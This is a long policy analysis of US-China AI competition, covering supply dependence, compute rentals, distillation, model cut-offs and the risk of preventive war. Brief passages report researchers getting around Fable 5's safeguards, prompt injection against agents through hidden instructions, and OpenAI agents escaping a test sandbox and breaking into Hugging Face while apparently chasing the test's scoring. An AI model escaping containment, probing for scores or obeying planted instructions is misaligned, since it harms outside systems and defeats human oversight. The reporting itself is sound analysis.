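Even with very fast research, a country would still need time to build factories. Suppose that replacing a lost input takes two years of research and three years of construction. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the research takes 0.2 years and the whole project takes 3.2 years instead of five. That is a 36 percent reduction, less than the half assumed in the earlier cut-off example. Instant research would save only another 0.2 years.

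| Speed of research | Speed of construction | Replacement time |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 5 years |
| 10 times faster | Normal | 3.2 years |
| Instant | Normal | 3 years |
| 10 times faster | 2 times faster | 1.7 years |
| 10 times faster | 4 times faster | 0.95 years |

Three years is a realistic figure for construction. Sytsma's engineering sources give 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. A new rare earth mine takes longer. At first, a stockpile would help more than highly capable AI. A one-year reserve would cut the time that the country in the example goes without the input from 3.2 years to 2.2, a larger reduction than any further improvement in research could achieve.

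The benefit of AI also depends on what a country is missing. If a project needs four years of research and one of construction, making the research ten times faster cuts the total from five years to 1.4. China's largest gaps, in advanced lithography and high-bandwidth memory, are mostly problems of know-how, although solving them also requires very precise manufacturing. The United States mainly lacks mines, refineries and magnet factories, which it already knows in principle how to build. So even if the United States developed AGI first, that AGI might do less to free it from Chinese metals than an equally capable one would do to free China from American chips.

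AI could sometimes make new construction unnecessary, for instance by designing a motor that existing factories can make without rare earths. AGI might find many more substitutes like Germany's synthetic nitrogen, though some would need new plants.

### When would robots remove the limit?

Robots would shorten replacement times once they could do most of the work of building and running a factory and a country had enough of them. Neither is true yet. In 2026, most buyers of humanoid robots were researchers and other robot makers.

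After robots learned the work, it would take time to build enough of them. A fleet that doubled every year would take about ten years to grow a thousandfold. If robots could build more robots and the fleet doubled every three months, it would take two and a half years. Davidson thinks physical infrastructure could double within weeks at the limits of technology. That is speculation about what physics might allow, but a government facing a shortage needs to know what its own factories could do that year.

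Few people have tried to work this out. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls for engineering studies of what AI would make possible, but identifies only one public example, Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could build. Similar studies of a rare earth refinery or a chip factory would clarify American and Chinese vulnerability more than another forecast of when AGI will arrive.

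Robots would also not speed up every stage. A new refinery needs permits and specialised equipment, and it has to test its process before it can sell anything. The IEA found that equipment for refineries and magnet factories can take several years to arrive. To shorten that wait, robots would also have to work in the factories that make the equipment.

Robots meant to end American dependence on China would themselves need magnets, batteries and actuators that come mostly from China, and Beijing could withhold them. Morgan Stanley estimates that using non-Chinese parts would nearly triple the cost of Tesla's humanoid robot. AGI might make the robots worth that price, but American suppliers would still have to produce the parts in large numbers. China already installs about nine times as many industrial robots a year as the United States and could probably use AGI to build new factories sooner.

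### From capability to power

CNAS describes five mechanisms through which AGI could alter the balance of power between the two countries:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people who run them
- downstream political effects

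AGI could directly replace a lost input only by increasing productive capacity. New weapons and influence over information could give the first owner other ways to put pressure on its rival, which might then hesitate to cut off supplies, but the first owner would still suffer if the supplies stopped. If it lost control of the AGI, it could end up worse off than a country that had waited. Political effects could go either way. If AGI put many people out of work, for instance, a government might be less able to ask the public to put up with shortages.

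As CNAS points out, AGI also has to beat the alternatives on cost. A substitute that costs ten times as much as the original will not sell in normal times, so no company will build a factory to make it before a crisis. But a government could subsidize the factory. For inputs that make up a tiny part of a product's cost, such as the rare earths in a car, the subsidy would be affordable even without AGI.

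There may also be no clear first owner. CNAS warns that AGI might arrive gradually, or in ways that outsiders cannot observe. One country could then be ahead in research and the other in factories, and each might believe it was winning. CNAS also advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, which assumes that the technology can be copied.

### Eight possible worlds

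Sullivan and Feldman (2026) discuss three uncertainties, including how long a lead would last, in their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Jake Sullivan was Biden's national security adviser while the chip controls took shape, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the US government. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or hit limits for a long time, whether followers will find it hard or easy to catch up, and whether China is racing to the frontier or focusing on using AI widely. With two answers to each question, there are eight possible worlds. The last column of the table applies them to the claim that AGI would free its first owner from dependence on the other country.

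| World | Superintelligence? | Catching up | Is China racing? | Likely result | Support for the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Something between an arms race and a space race | Strong, for whichever country wins |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | The United States alone at the frontier | Strong, for the United States |
| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Superintelligence spreads to many countries and groups | Weak; both countries gain the same abilities |
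| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | A brief American lead | Weak, unless the United States can block others in time |
| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | A long contest in innovation | Weak; a lead helps with some inputs |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | A comfortable American lead | Weak; the lead lasts, but so do most dependencies |
| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | A race to spread AI systems abroad | None |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | Ordinary competition for markets, as with 5G networks | None |

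Only the first two of the eight worlds offer much support. The worlds are not equally likely, so this count does not give a probability, and Sullivan and Feldman do not estimate one. They want officials to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and hedge against the others.

The three questions also affect one another. Sullivan and Feldman expect that China would start racing almost immediately if the United States reached superintelligence, so the second world might not last. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not yet guide Chinese AI developers as it does those in Silicon Valley, though early American success could change that.

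None of the framework's questions covers how quickly a country can build things. But Sullivan and Feldman say that computing power, energy, robotics and advanced manufacturing will matter in most of the worlds. In the first world, where being first matters most, they expect Washington to need its allies' help to tighten export controls. So even in that world, the United States would depend on other countries until it had won, and probably for some time afterwards.

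The first two worlds should therefore each be divided by whether factories can be built much faster than today. If they can, the first owner might escape its dependence before its rival could respond. Otherwise, its lead must last longer than the replacement time for it to become free while its rival is still dependent. In the example with fast research and ordinary construction, the lead would have to exceed 3.2 years, but the average Chinese lag since 2023 has been seven months. With a lead that short, China would have its own AGI more than two years before the first American replacement plant opened, and would be using it to replace American chips. In the meantime, Beijing could still withhold magnets, and would have a reason to do so because it would fear what the United States was about to become.

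## Where would friction move once both countries rely on AI?

Neither country is likely to stop needing the other's chips or metals soon, even with AGI. As both come to rely on AI, they will have new things to fight over: time on rented computers, the answers models give, and permission to keep using a model. They will also have more to lose from attacks and accidents. Several of these disputes have already begun. They often take place in other countries, because the United States and China each have strong models of their own and compete to supply everyone else.

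### Renting computing power abroad

A company can use a chip without owning it by renting time on it in a data centre over the internet. American export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips, but for years appeared to leave them free to rent those chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then regularly ranked among the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips, and that new data centres there supplied computing power to China.

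*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives some examples. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips in Southeast Asia.

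The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. If Chinese companies lost this rented capacity, their other sources would have to grow by nearly half to replace it. Such forecasts are rough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes its own estimate as reliable only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because outsiders don't know how much computing power Chinese companies rent or how many chips they smuggle.

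The US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting these rentals on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). As Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains, a supplier of advanced American chips needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide a Chinese company with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how much calculation chips can do. The rule also covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, outside firms that train models for them, and companies from other restricted countries such as Russia and Iran. It exempts systems that only recommend products or content, though Katten notes that the rule's preamble casts some doubt on this exemption.

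The limit is low, at about 750 of Nvidia's older H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. If the more advanced chips are comparable to those in Tan's examples, INF Tech was renting about seven times the limit and Tencent about 45 times. Yet Tan says even INF Tech's 2,300 chips were far too few to train a new frontier model. The rule therefore restricts a lot of ordinary business as well as the most advanced research.

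Losing rented chips can hurt a Chinese company sooner than losing the right to buy new ones. Data centres that already rent more than the limit to a Chinese company have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. That deadline falls about five weeks after the Busan truce is due to end. Washington cannot switch off a data centre in Malaysia, though. An owner that ignores the deadline risks losing future access to American chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, but that threat works only while the owner wants more of them.

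Six months before the rule, Tan warned that Washington could use this leverage only once. The licensing system gives Washington a little more flexibility, because officials can approve some rentals and refuse others, as China does with rare earth exports, and could offer approvals in trade talks. But Chinese companies had reserved much of this capacity for five to seven years, and they may not sign such contracts again if they could lose their licences partway through.

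The rule may also deprive American intelligence agencies of a source of information. US law lets them collect data about foreigners abroad from American cloud providers, and Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in other countries for this reason. In Farrell and Newman's terms, shutting out Chinese customers gives up some of the panopticon effect to gain a chokepoint. Some customers may then turn to smugglers. Epoch AI describes a case in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that was sending them on to China. One of Supermicro's founders has pleaded not guilty.

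The department's legal authority is also in doubt. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that officials used to advise that selling computing power as a service was not an export. They also supported a bill to give the department authority over such sales. The House of Representatives passed it in January 2026, but it has not become law. The department now says its rules have covered these rentals since 2023. Beijing has less reason to make concessions if it expects an American court to strike the rule down.

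The restrictions also hurt other countries. Data centres in Southeast Asia stand to lose Chinese customers, and most advanced chips going to the five countries named in the rule now need a licence unless the recipient is an American company. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also imposes a licence requirement on the United Arab Emirates and will immediately disrupt some chip designers in Israel. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of interfering in normal trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026), and some of the governments hosting the data centres may privately agree.

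### Copying a model

A developer with access to a model can also copy some of its abilities. In distillation, the developer sends a leading model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This avoids much of the cost of finding out how to get such good answers, even though the developer never sees the original model's weights, which are its trained parameters.

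The US government has accused half a dozen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba's AI unit, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Beijing calls the accusations unfounded. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) notes that to settle the dispute, the two governments would have to agree on what counts as improper distillation and how to gather evidence of it.

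Such evidence would be hard to interpret. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, which almost matched the leading American models, a White House official accused the company of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips and using them remotely through Thailand. Moonshot has not responded. Kimi K3's strength could have come from rented or smuggled chips, distillation, or the company's own research, and testing the finished model would not reveal how much each contributed. American companies can search their records for suspicious accounts, but they also compete with the companies they accuse.

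Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, doubts that copying explains most Chinese progress. He says researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers and that most or all AI developers distil one another's models. His figures show that Chinese companies could have made these advances themselves, but not that they did. American companies also borrow from Chinese ones. Cursor, an American maker of coding tools, presented as its own an advanced coding model that turned out to be an adapted version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

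Distillation weakens the case for selling foreign customers access to AI models to keep them dependent, because it also gives competitors more answers to train their own models on. If a Chinese developer has already copied most of what it wanted, cutting off its access gives Washington little leverage.

Theft of a model's weights would be more serious. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could run it on far fewer chips than the maker needed to train it, and would still have the complete model after the owner changed its passwords.

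American accusations against Chinese companies have centred on distillation and chips, not stolen weights. Graylin mentions an accidental leak of the source code for Anthropic's coding tool, and reports that unauthorised people gained access to Mythos, a powerful model from the same company. Neither incident was the theft of a model, but both suggest that models are hard to keep secret. The November rule also removed a licensing requirement for exporting advanced model weights, but the government had never enforced it, and it would not have prevented theft.

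### When a supplier turns off a model

On 12 June 2026 the US government showed how quickly a country can cut off access to an American model. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without an export licence, even inside the United States. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that the department issued the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with more safeguards, had been available for a few days.

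The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone, including Americans, as Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* explains. The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then the government had also let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again.

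The US government ordered foreign access to Fable 5 blocked after Amazon researchers got around the model's safeguards by asking it to identify weaknesses in software. In one case, it wrote code showing how to exploit a weakness. The government was not trying to win concessions from another country. According to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic called the order disproportionate. The company said that several less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses. If so, the order did little to deny foreigners that ability.

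The episode is mixed evidence of leverage. The government could stop the service within hours, far faster than any mineral ban could cause a shortage. But it could not do so without cutting off American users too, and critics said the shutdown gave Chinese developers time to catch up, as NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Anthropic could make a future cut-off narrower by verifying its customers' nationality in advance. Foreign users also had only a few days to build Fable 5 into their work, so the shutdown shows little about how disruptive losing a model would be after several years of heavy use.

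A government can also use access as a reward by deciding who gets a new model first. In late June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request, though it warned that such oversight "should not become the long-term default". Anthropic has been working with officials to extend Mythos 5 to more American and foreign partners, who use it to defend against hackers. An ally waiting for that protection has a reason to stay on good terms with Washington. China has less reason to, because it has its own capable models.

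### Why a downloaded model is harder to take away

When people use a cloud model, the maker's computers process every request, so the maker can see how they use it, raise the price, change the model or refuse requests. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it without contacting the maker, who can only stop publishing new versions.

Suppose a country gets $100 million a month in benefits from a foreign model and needs three months to switch to another. If the maker runs the model and cuts off access, the country loses $300 million. If the country has downloaded the model, it loses only the improvements it would have received. Suppose those would have steadily raised the monthly benefit by $2.5 million each month. After three months, the country is losing $7.5 million a month and has lost about $11 million in total. If progress were twice as fast, that total would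 double but still be far below $300 million.

In practice, many people use open-weight models on someone else's servers. The maker cannot cut them off there, but the server's owner can.

| | Cloud model run by its maker | Open-weight model on a rented server | Open-weight model on the user's own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop it at once? | The maker | The server's owner | Only the user |
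| Who can see how people use it? | The maker | Possibly the server's owner | Only the user |
| What would a cut-off take away? | The whole service | The server, but not the model | New versions and replacement chips |
| Who can fix a dangerous flaw? | The maker, for everyone | The server's owner | Each user separately |

The last row shows a disadvantage of downloadable models. After the June order, Anthropic built a filter that it says blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time. Because its models run in the cloud, it could protect every user at once. The maker of a downloaded model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and a criminal would keep using the old one.

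### How other countries choose

Most governments and companies outside the United States and China choose between American closed models, which are usually somewhat better, and Chinese open-weight ones, which are cheaper. Graylin says recent Chinese models performed within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. He reports more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models and over 180,000 adapted versions. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, were Chinese.

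These numbers probably exaggerate how much the world relies on Chinese AI. One developer can download a model many times, and big companies often buy access directly from the maker. Rhodium Group finds that companies increasingly combine American models for complex work with cheap open-weight models for routine tasks. According to Rhodium, the Fable 5 shutdown made open-weight models more attractive, because foreign governments and companies saw how suddenly they could lose access to a closed model.

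Beijing gains much less power over a country that runs Qwen on its own servers than Washington gains over a country that runs its offices on an American cloud service. Chinese developers can't see how people use downloaded copies. China can still benefit as these copies spread, because engineers learn to work with Chinese systems and may later buy Chinese chips and devices. But this influence over markets and technical standards is harder to use in a crisis than control of a cloud service.

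Some Chinese companies also sell access to their models instead of only offering them as downloads. MiniMax gets about 70 percent of its revenue from selling access abroad, and Beijing could order it to stop. Most Chinese models also run on Nvidia chips, and Tan notes that Chinese suppliers have too few AI chips to export many. A country that chooses a Chinese model to avoid depending on Washington may therefore still need American hardware.

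### Exposure that comes from using AI

Relying on AI creates dangers even if nobody withholds anything. AI concentrates work that people used to do in thousands of offices into a small number of data centres, which need constant power, cooling and network connections. A country that runs its AI on ten equal data centres at 80 percent of capacity can lose two and carry on, but losing three would stop an eighth of the work. With the same capacity spread over 100 sites, losing three would hardly matter. Big sites are cheaper to run, so companies build more concentrated systems than a defence ministry would choose.

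Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad, for example in Indonesia, cannot protect the data centres they use from an American order, a local power cut or an attack, and Beijing has few ways to do so.

AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, add weak points. An agent may be able to read a company's messages, change its code and pay its suppliers. An attacker who fools the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a document it reads, may be able to do the same things. If thousands of companies use the same model, one trick may work on all of them. Rhodium Group warns that connecting AI to sensors, devices and infrastructure will give attackers many more ways in.

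AI also makes attacks easier. Rhodium describes Mythos as able to find unknown software flaws and exploit them at scale, and expects China to match it within months. China has said it worries that Mythos could become a weapon against its interests. But it is hard to gain leverage by threatening a cyberattack, because a government that describes the flaw it plans to exploit gives its rival a chance to fix it, and one that keeps the flaw secret may not be believed. Graylin considers criminals and terrorists a more certain danger than states, because governments fear retaliation. His argument is weaker if a state thinks it can attack without being identified.

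In 2026 AI agents also attacked outside systems without anyone ordering them to. In the best-known case, OpenAI agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. They were serving no government's purpose, and no government could have demanded anything in return for stopping them, because none controlled them.

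An accident like this could hurt either country, wherever the agents came from. The affected country might also mistake it for a deliberate attack and retaliate, particularly during a crisis. Some security specialists have proposed a hotline for warning the other side, and in September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

### How these disputes differ from a tariff dispute

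| | Tariff dispute | Disputes over AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Governments publish tariff rates, and customs records show the trade | Most rentals, distillation and hacking happen out of public view |
| Speed | Prices and supplies usually change over weeks or months | A supplier can end access within hours, and an attack may come without warning |
| Attribution | The government that imposes a tariff announces it | Companies and governments can deny distillation or hacking |
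| Reversibility | A government can remove a tariff | A supplier can restore access, but nobody can recall stolen or downloaded weights |
| Who acts | Governments set the rates and companies respond | Companies hold the models, records and data centres, and sometimes act before governments do |

Promises to refrain from distillation, theft and cyberattacks are much harder to check than promises not to raise tariffs. Governments can trade one tariff cut for another because each can easily see whether the other has kept its word. A government that promises not to distil a rival's models may not know everything its own companies are doing.

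It is much weaker for rented chips and access to models. The November rule is a public document of 132 pages, and Beijing objected to it the next day. Its 90-day deadline gives companies more warning than they had in April 2025, when tariffs rose above 100 percent within days. The June order was also public. China's slow approval of rare earth exports is harder to see than either measure, although it is part of an ordinary trade dispute.

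Trade restrictions differ less in how reversible they are than it first appears, because customers can stay away even after a government lifts them. Beijing held back Nvidia's H200 chips even after Washington allowed their sale. Foreign companies that lost access to Fable 5 for nearly three weeks may keep an open-weight model ready in case they lose access again.

Companies have more freedom to act than they do in a tariff dispute. Earlier in November, before the Commerce Department issued its rule, Nvidia told data centres to get at least 51 percent of their business from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. But governments can still overrule companies, as happened with the June order.

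Governments can also turn an AI dispute into a trade dispute. Under the November rule, Washington can consider import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion, so Malaysia or Thailand could lose export sales because of who rents its data centres. Beijing has so far kept the dispute over rentals separate from its truce with Washington. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told Bloomberg that China "retains a re-escalation switch" in case American chip restrictions go further. Its controls on rare earths and other metals are an obvious option.

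## Could a fast shift in power lead to war?

The United States and China have so far used licences, tariffs and accusations in their dispute over AI. AGI could make war more likely if it made one country much stronger than the other within a few years. The weaker country's government would know its position was about to get worse and might decide to fight while it still had a chance of winning. Political scientists call this a preventive war.

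### The commitment problem

War is so destructive that there is almost always a settlement both sides would prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why governments sometimes fail to reach one. Part of his answer is that they hide what they know. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan knew more about both armies but could not correct the Russians' mistake, because the Russians would not have believed a boast and revealing Japan's plan would have made it less likely to work.

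Fearon's other main explanation, the commitment problem, applies even when both governments are fully informed. A rising power can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can make it keep the promise. Fearon thinks this problem drives preventive wars. He cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who believed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

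Suppose two countries must divide a prize worth 1, such as control of a territory, in each of two periods. One country is declining, so its probability of winning a war falls from p in the first period to q in the second. The winner of a war takes the whole prize from then on, and the declining country loses c by fighting. That country values a prize in the second period at only a fraction d of one in the first.

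If it fights now, it can expect

p × (1 + d) − c

If it waits, it can expect at most

1 + d × max(q − c, 0)

The 1 is the whole of today's prize, the most the rising country can offer to keep the peace. In the second period, the rising country will offer only what its rival could expect to get by fighting, q − c, or nothing if war would cost the rival more than it could expect to win.

The table uses p = 0.7, c = 0.2 and d = 0.9.

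| Chance of winning later (q) | Fighting now | Waiting, at best | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.27 | Waiting |
| 0.34 | 1.13 | 1.13 | About equal |
| 0.1 | 1.13 | 1.00 | Fighting |

The two countries can still reach a deal if one faces a modest decline in power. With the largest decline, the declining country does better by fighting, even if its rival offers it everything today. Both would gain if the rising country could bind itself to share the later prize, but it has no reason to share once it is strong. The declining country fights to avoid the terms it would have to accept later, even if it does not expect an attack.

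Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds that large, rapid shifts in power also explain two other kinds of war. In one, countries bargain over something that will affect their future strength, as Britain and Germany did over Czechoslovakia in 1938. In the other, attacking first brings a large advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunmen who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. In his model, no peace can hold if striking first instead of second raises a country's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of the value of what is in dispute. If war costs each side 20% of that value, the advantage would have to exceed 40 percentage points. Fearon doubts that even the leaders of 1914 saw their situation this way. He thinks smaller first-strike advantages matter mainly because they leave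 fewer deals that both sides would keep.

Powell also describes a slower route to war. A government may prefer to fight if deterring a rival forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. An AI race that became more expensive every year could create this incentive without any sudden breakthrough.

### What the example leaves out

The example ends after two periods, so it may understate the risk of war. If a third period also has a prize, and the declining country's chance of winning stays at 0.5, fighting at the start yields 1.70 and waiting yields 1.68. The smaller shift would then be just enough to cause a war, because an early victory would secure the prize for longer.

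It also assumes that a victory settles the matter for good, which may make war look more useful than it is. If a victory had only an even chance of lasting into the second period, fighting would yield about 0.82, and waiting would be better even after the largest shift. With these numbers, a victory would need almost an 80 percent chance of lasting for war to make sense.

The model also assumes that both governments know the exact values of p and q, but nobody can reliably estimate how AGI would affect a war. Better information would not always make war less likely. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it grew more certain about what Hitler wanted.

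### Who would attack, and how?

Either country could be the declining one. If American companies seemed close to AGI, Beijing might fear that its bargaining position was about to collapse. Washington might fear the same if Chinese companies were ahead. Even a country that already had AGI might see itself as declining, because its lead could be short. Goldstein and Salib (2025) warn in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that such a country could be tempted to attack before its rivals caught up. If the United States had AGI and Chinese developers stayed only months behind, Washington might think it had to decide quickly whether to attack.

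China would find an American promise of restraint especially hard to believe. A president who promised not to use AGI against China would be promising on behalf of later presidents, about abilities nobody had yet seen. Private companies would probably own the technology, and they might be under pressure to sell it to the armed forces.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection commissioned by RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, contains conflicting views on how dangerous such a shift would be. In a chapter on attacks meant to stop a rival from developing AGI, Karl Mueller points out that fear of a rival's AI would lead to war only if deterrence also failed, meaning that leaders decided using force was worth the risk. Most governments that hate or fear each other never make that decision.

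An attack could fall short of full-scale war. Mueller's list of possible attacks includes missile strikes on data centres, cyberattacks, sabotage, and the assassination of researchers. The smaller attacks are harder to deter, because the victim may not be able to prove who was responsible and may not think a minor loss justifies major retaliation. They also do less damage. A government could therefore persuade itself to launch an operation that is too small to stop its rival but serious enough to start a larger conflict.

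Large attacks might not work either. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He adds that neither could easily tell when its rival had advanced far enough to make an attack necessary. In terms of the example, a victory would be unlikely to last, which is a strong reason not to fight.

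China may also have a better option. Mueller suggests that Beijing could let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, copy the results through espionage, and aim to be better at using them. That would give it good reason not to bomb the laboratories it was learning from. But this plan depends on China being able to catch up. Mueller likens a China that expected a decisive defeat in the AI race to Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war because they thought the alternative was worse.

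### Would nuclear weapons still prevent a war?

Fearon, who also contributed a chapter to the 2025 collection, thinks AGI is unlikely to give any country the power to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. Before nuclear weapons, a country generally had to defeat an enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. Nuclear weapons now make even North Korea very dangerous to invade, though it has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population. A country that used AGI to become far richer, or to build far better drones, would still face the same danger if it invaded the United States or China.

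Fearon compares war between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the dispute. A conflict between nuclear powers is closer to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can hold out against a stronger opponent.

The threat of nuclear retaliation raises c, the expected loss from fighting, in the two-period example. After the largest shift, fighting yields 1.33 − c and waiting yields 1.00, so war stops being worthwhile once c exceeds 0.33. For any government, losing several major cities would be much worse than losing a third of most prizes it might fight over.

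To escape this danger, a country with AGI would have to destroy almost all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, or stop almost all of those launched in return. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has claimed that superintelligent systems could find the weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Fearon lists several reasons to doubt this:

- The attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried weapons at the same time.
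- Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack under real conditions.
- The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or even move missile submarines into large lakes.
- A country facing excellent missile defences could deliver a bomb in another way, for example by smuggling it into a port.

Countries have already looked for ways around missile defence. According to Fearon, Russian concern about American defences appears to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range.

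Goldstein and Salib are less sure, but they also see obstacles. Nuclear weapons are simple machines by modern standards, they are not connected to a network, and seawater limits how far the sound of a submarine's engine carries. An AI system might find it easier to interfere with the systems that transmit launch orders. Their larger worry is that frightened governments would protect their weapons in dangerous ways. They might give more people the authority to launch, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps stopping them. These changes could make an accidental nuclear war more likely even if deterrence survived. Fearon accepts that such an arms race would be risky, but he thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and that mutual fear during a crisis would be the greater danger.

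In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the scholar Qi Haotian writes that AI could help the stronger side find and strike the other's nuclear forces. The weaker side might then face a "use it or lose it" choice. Qi does not say which country he considers weaker, but China has more reason to worry than the United States because it has fewer nuclear weapons.

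Nuclear weapons protect only what a country would plausibly risk its own cities to defend. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib expect that a country with AGI could win many conventional wars away from its rival's territory. If China developed AGI first, the United States could probably still defend itself but might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

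### Taiwan's chip factories

The United States and China could go to war over Taiwan even without AI, because Beijing claims the island and the United States might defend it. TSMC's factories there make Nvidia's chips, which gives both countries another reason to care about the island.

Taiwan's chip factories could deter China from attacking. An invasion or blockade would probably stop production, even if China captured the buildings intact, because the factories depend on imported materials and on foreign companies to maintain the machines. China would then lose an important supply, since most of its AI computing power depends on American chips, and most of those are made in Taiwan. That would add to c, the amount China loses by fighting. If c were otherwise 0.2, losing the chips would have to add another 0.13 to make fighting unattractive after the largest shift. American export controls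 reduce this deterrent effect, which is Fishman's trade-off between weakening China now and deterring it later.

Taiwan's chip factories could also give China a reason to attack. American AI companies have data centres in many places but rely heavily on Taiwan for new chips. A blockade of the island could slow all of these companies at once without a strike on the American mainland. China would suffer too, but it has its own chipmakers, and the United States has much more AI production to lose.

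A blockade would leave the chips already in American data centres running, though. Sytsma's simulations also suggest it would have the least effect on AI that was improving itself, the kind Beijing would have most reason to fear. To have much effect, a blockade would have to come early, when Chinese leaders would know least about whether they needed it.

Powell's work suggests why a deal over Taiwan would be difficult. Control of its chip factories would change each side's strength in the next dispute, much as control of Czechoslovakia did in 1938. If Beijing gained control and promised to keep supplying American companies, Washington would have no way to enforce the promise. Moving more production to the United States would make Taiwan a less useful target, but it might also make Americans less willing to defend it.

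AGI could also affect how a war is fought. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific, which are already vulnerable to missiles, at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He guesses that AGI would favour defenders overall, because attackers have to expose themselves to take territory. But a defender that was slow to adopt AGI could still lose before that advantage mattered. Mueller adds that in a war over Taiwan, either country might attack the other's AI industry even if AI had not caused the war.

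### Would gradual progress be safer?

Mazarr expects AI to advance through thousands of small steps, rather than the sudden leap to superintelligence that people usually picture, with rapid progress in some fields and little in others. Biology and strategic decision-making, for instance, may be too complex for greater intelligence to produce steady gains. Even when AI makes a discovery, people will need time to test it and manufacture products based on it. If he is right, no single moment would give one country complete dominance, so its rival would never face an obvious last chance to attack.

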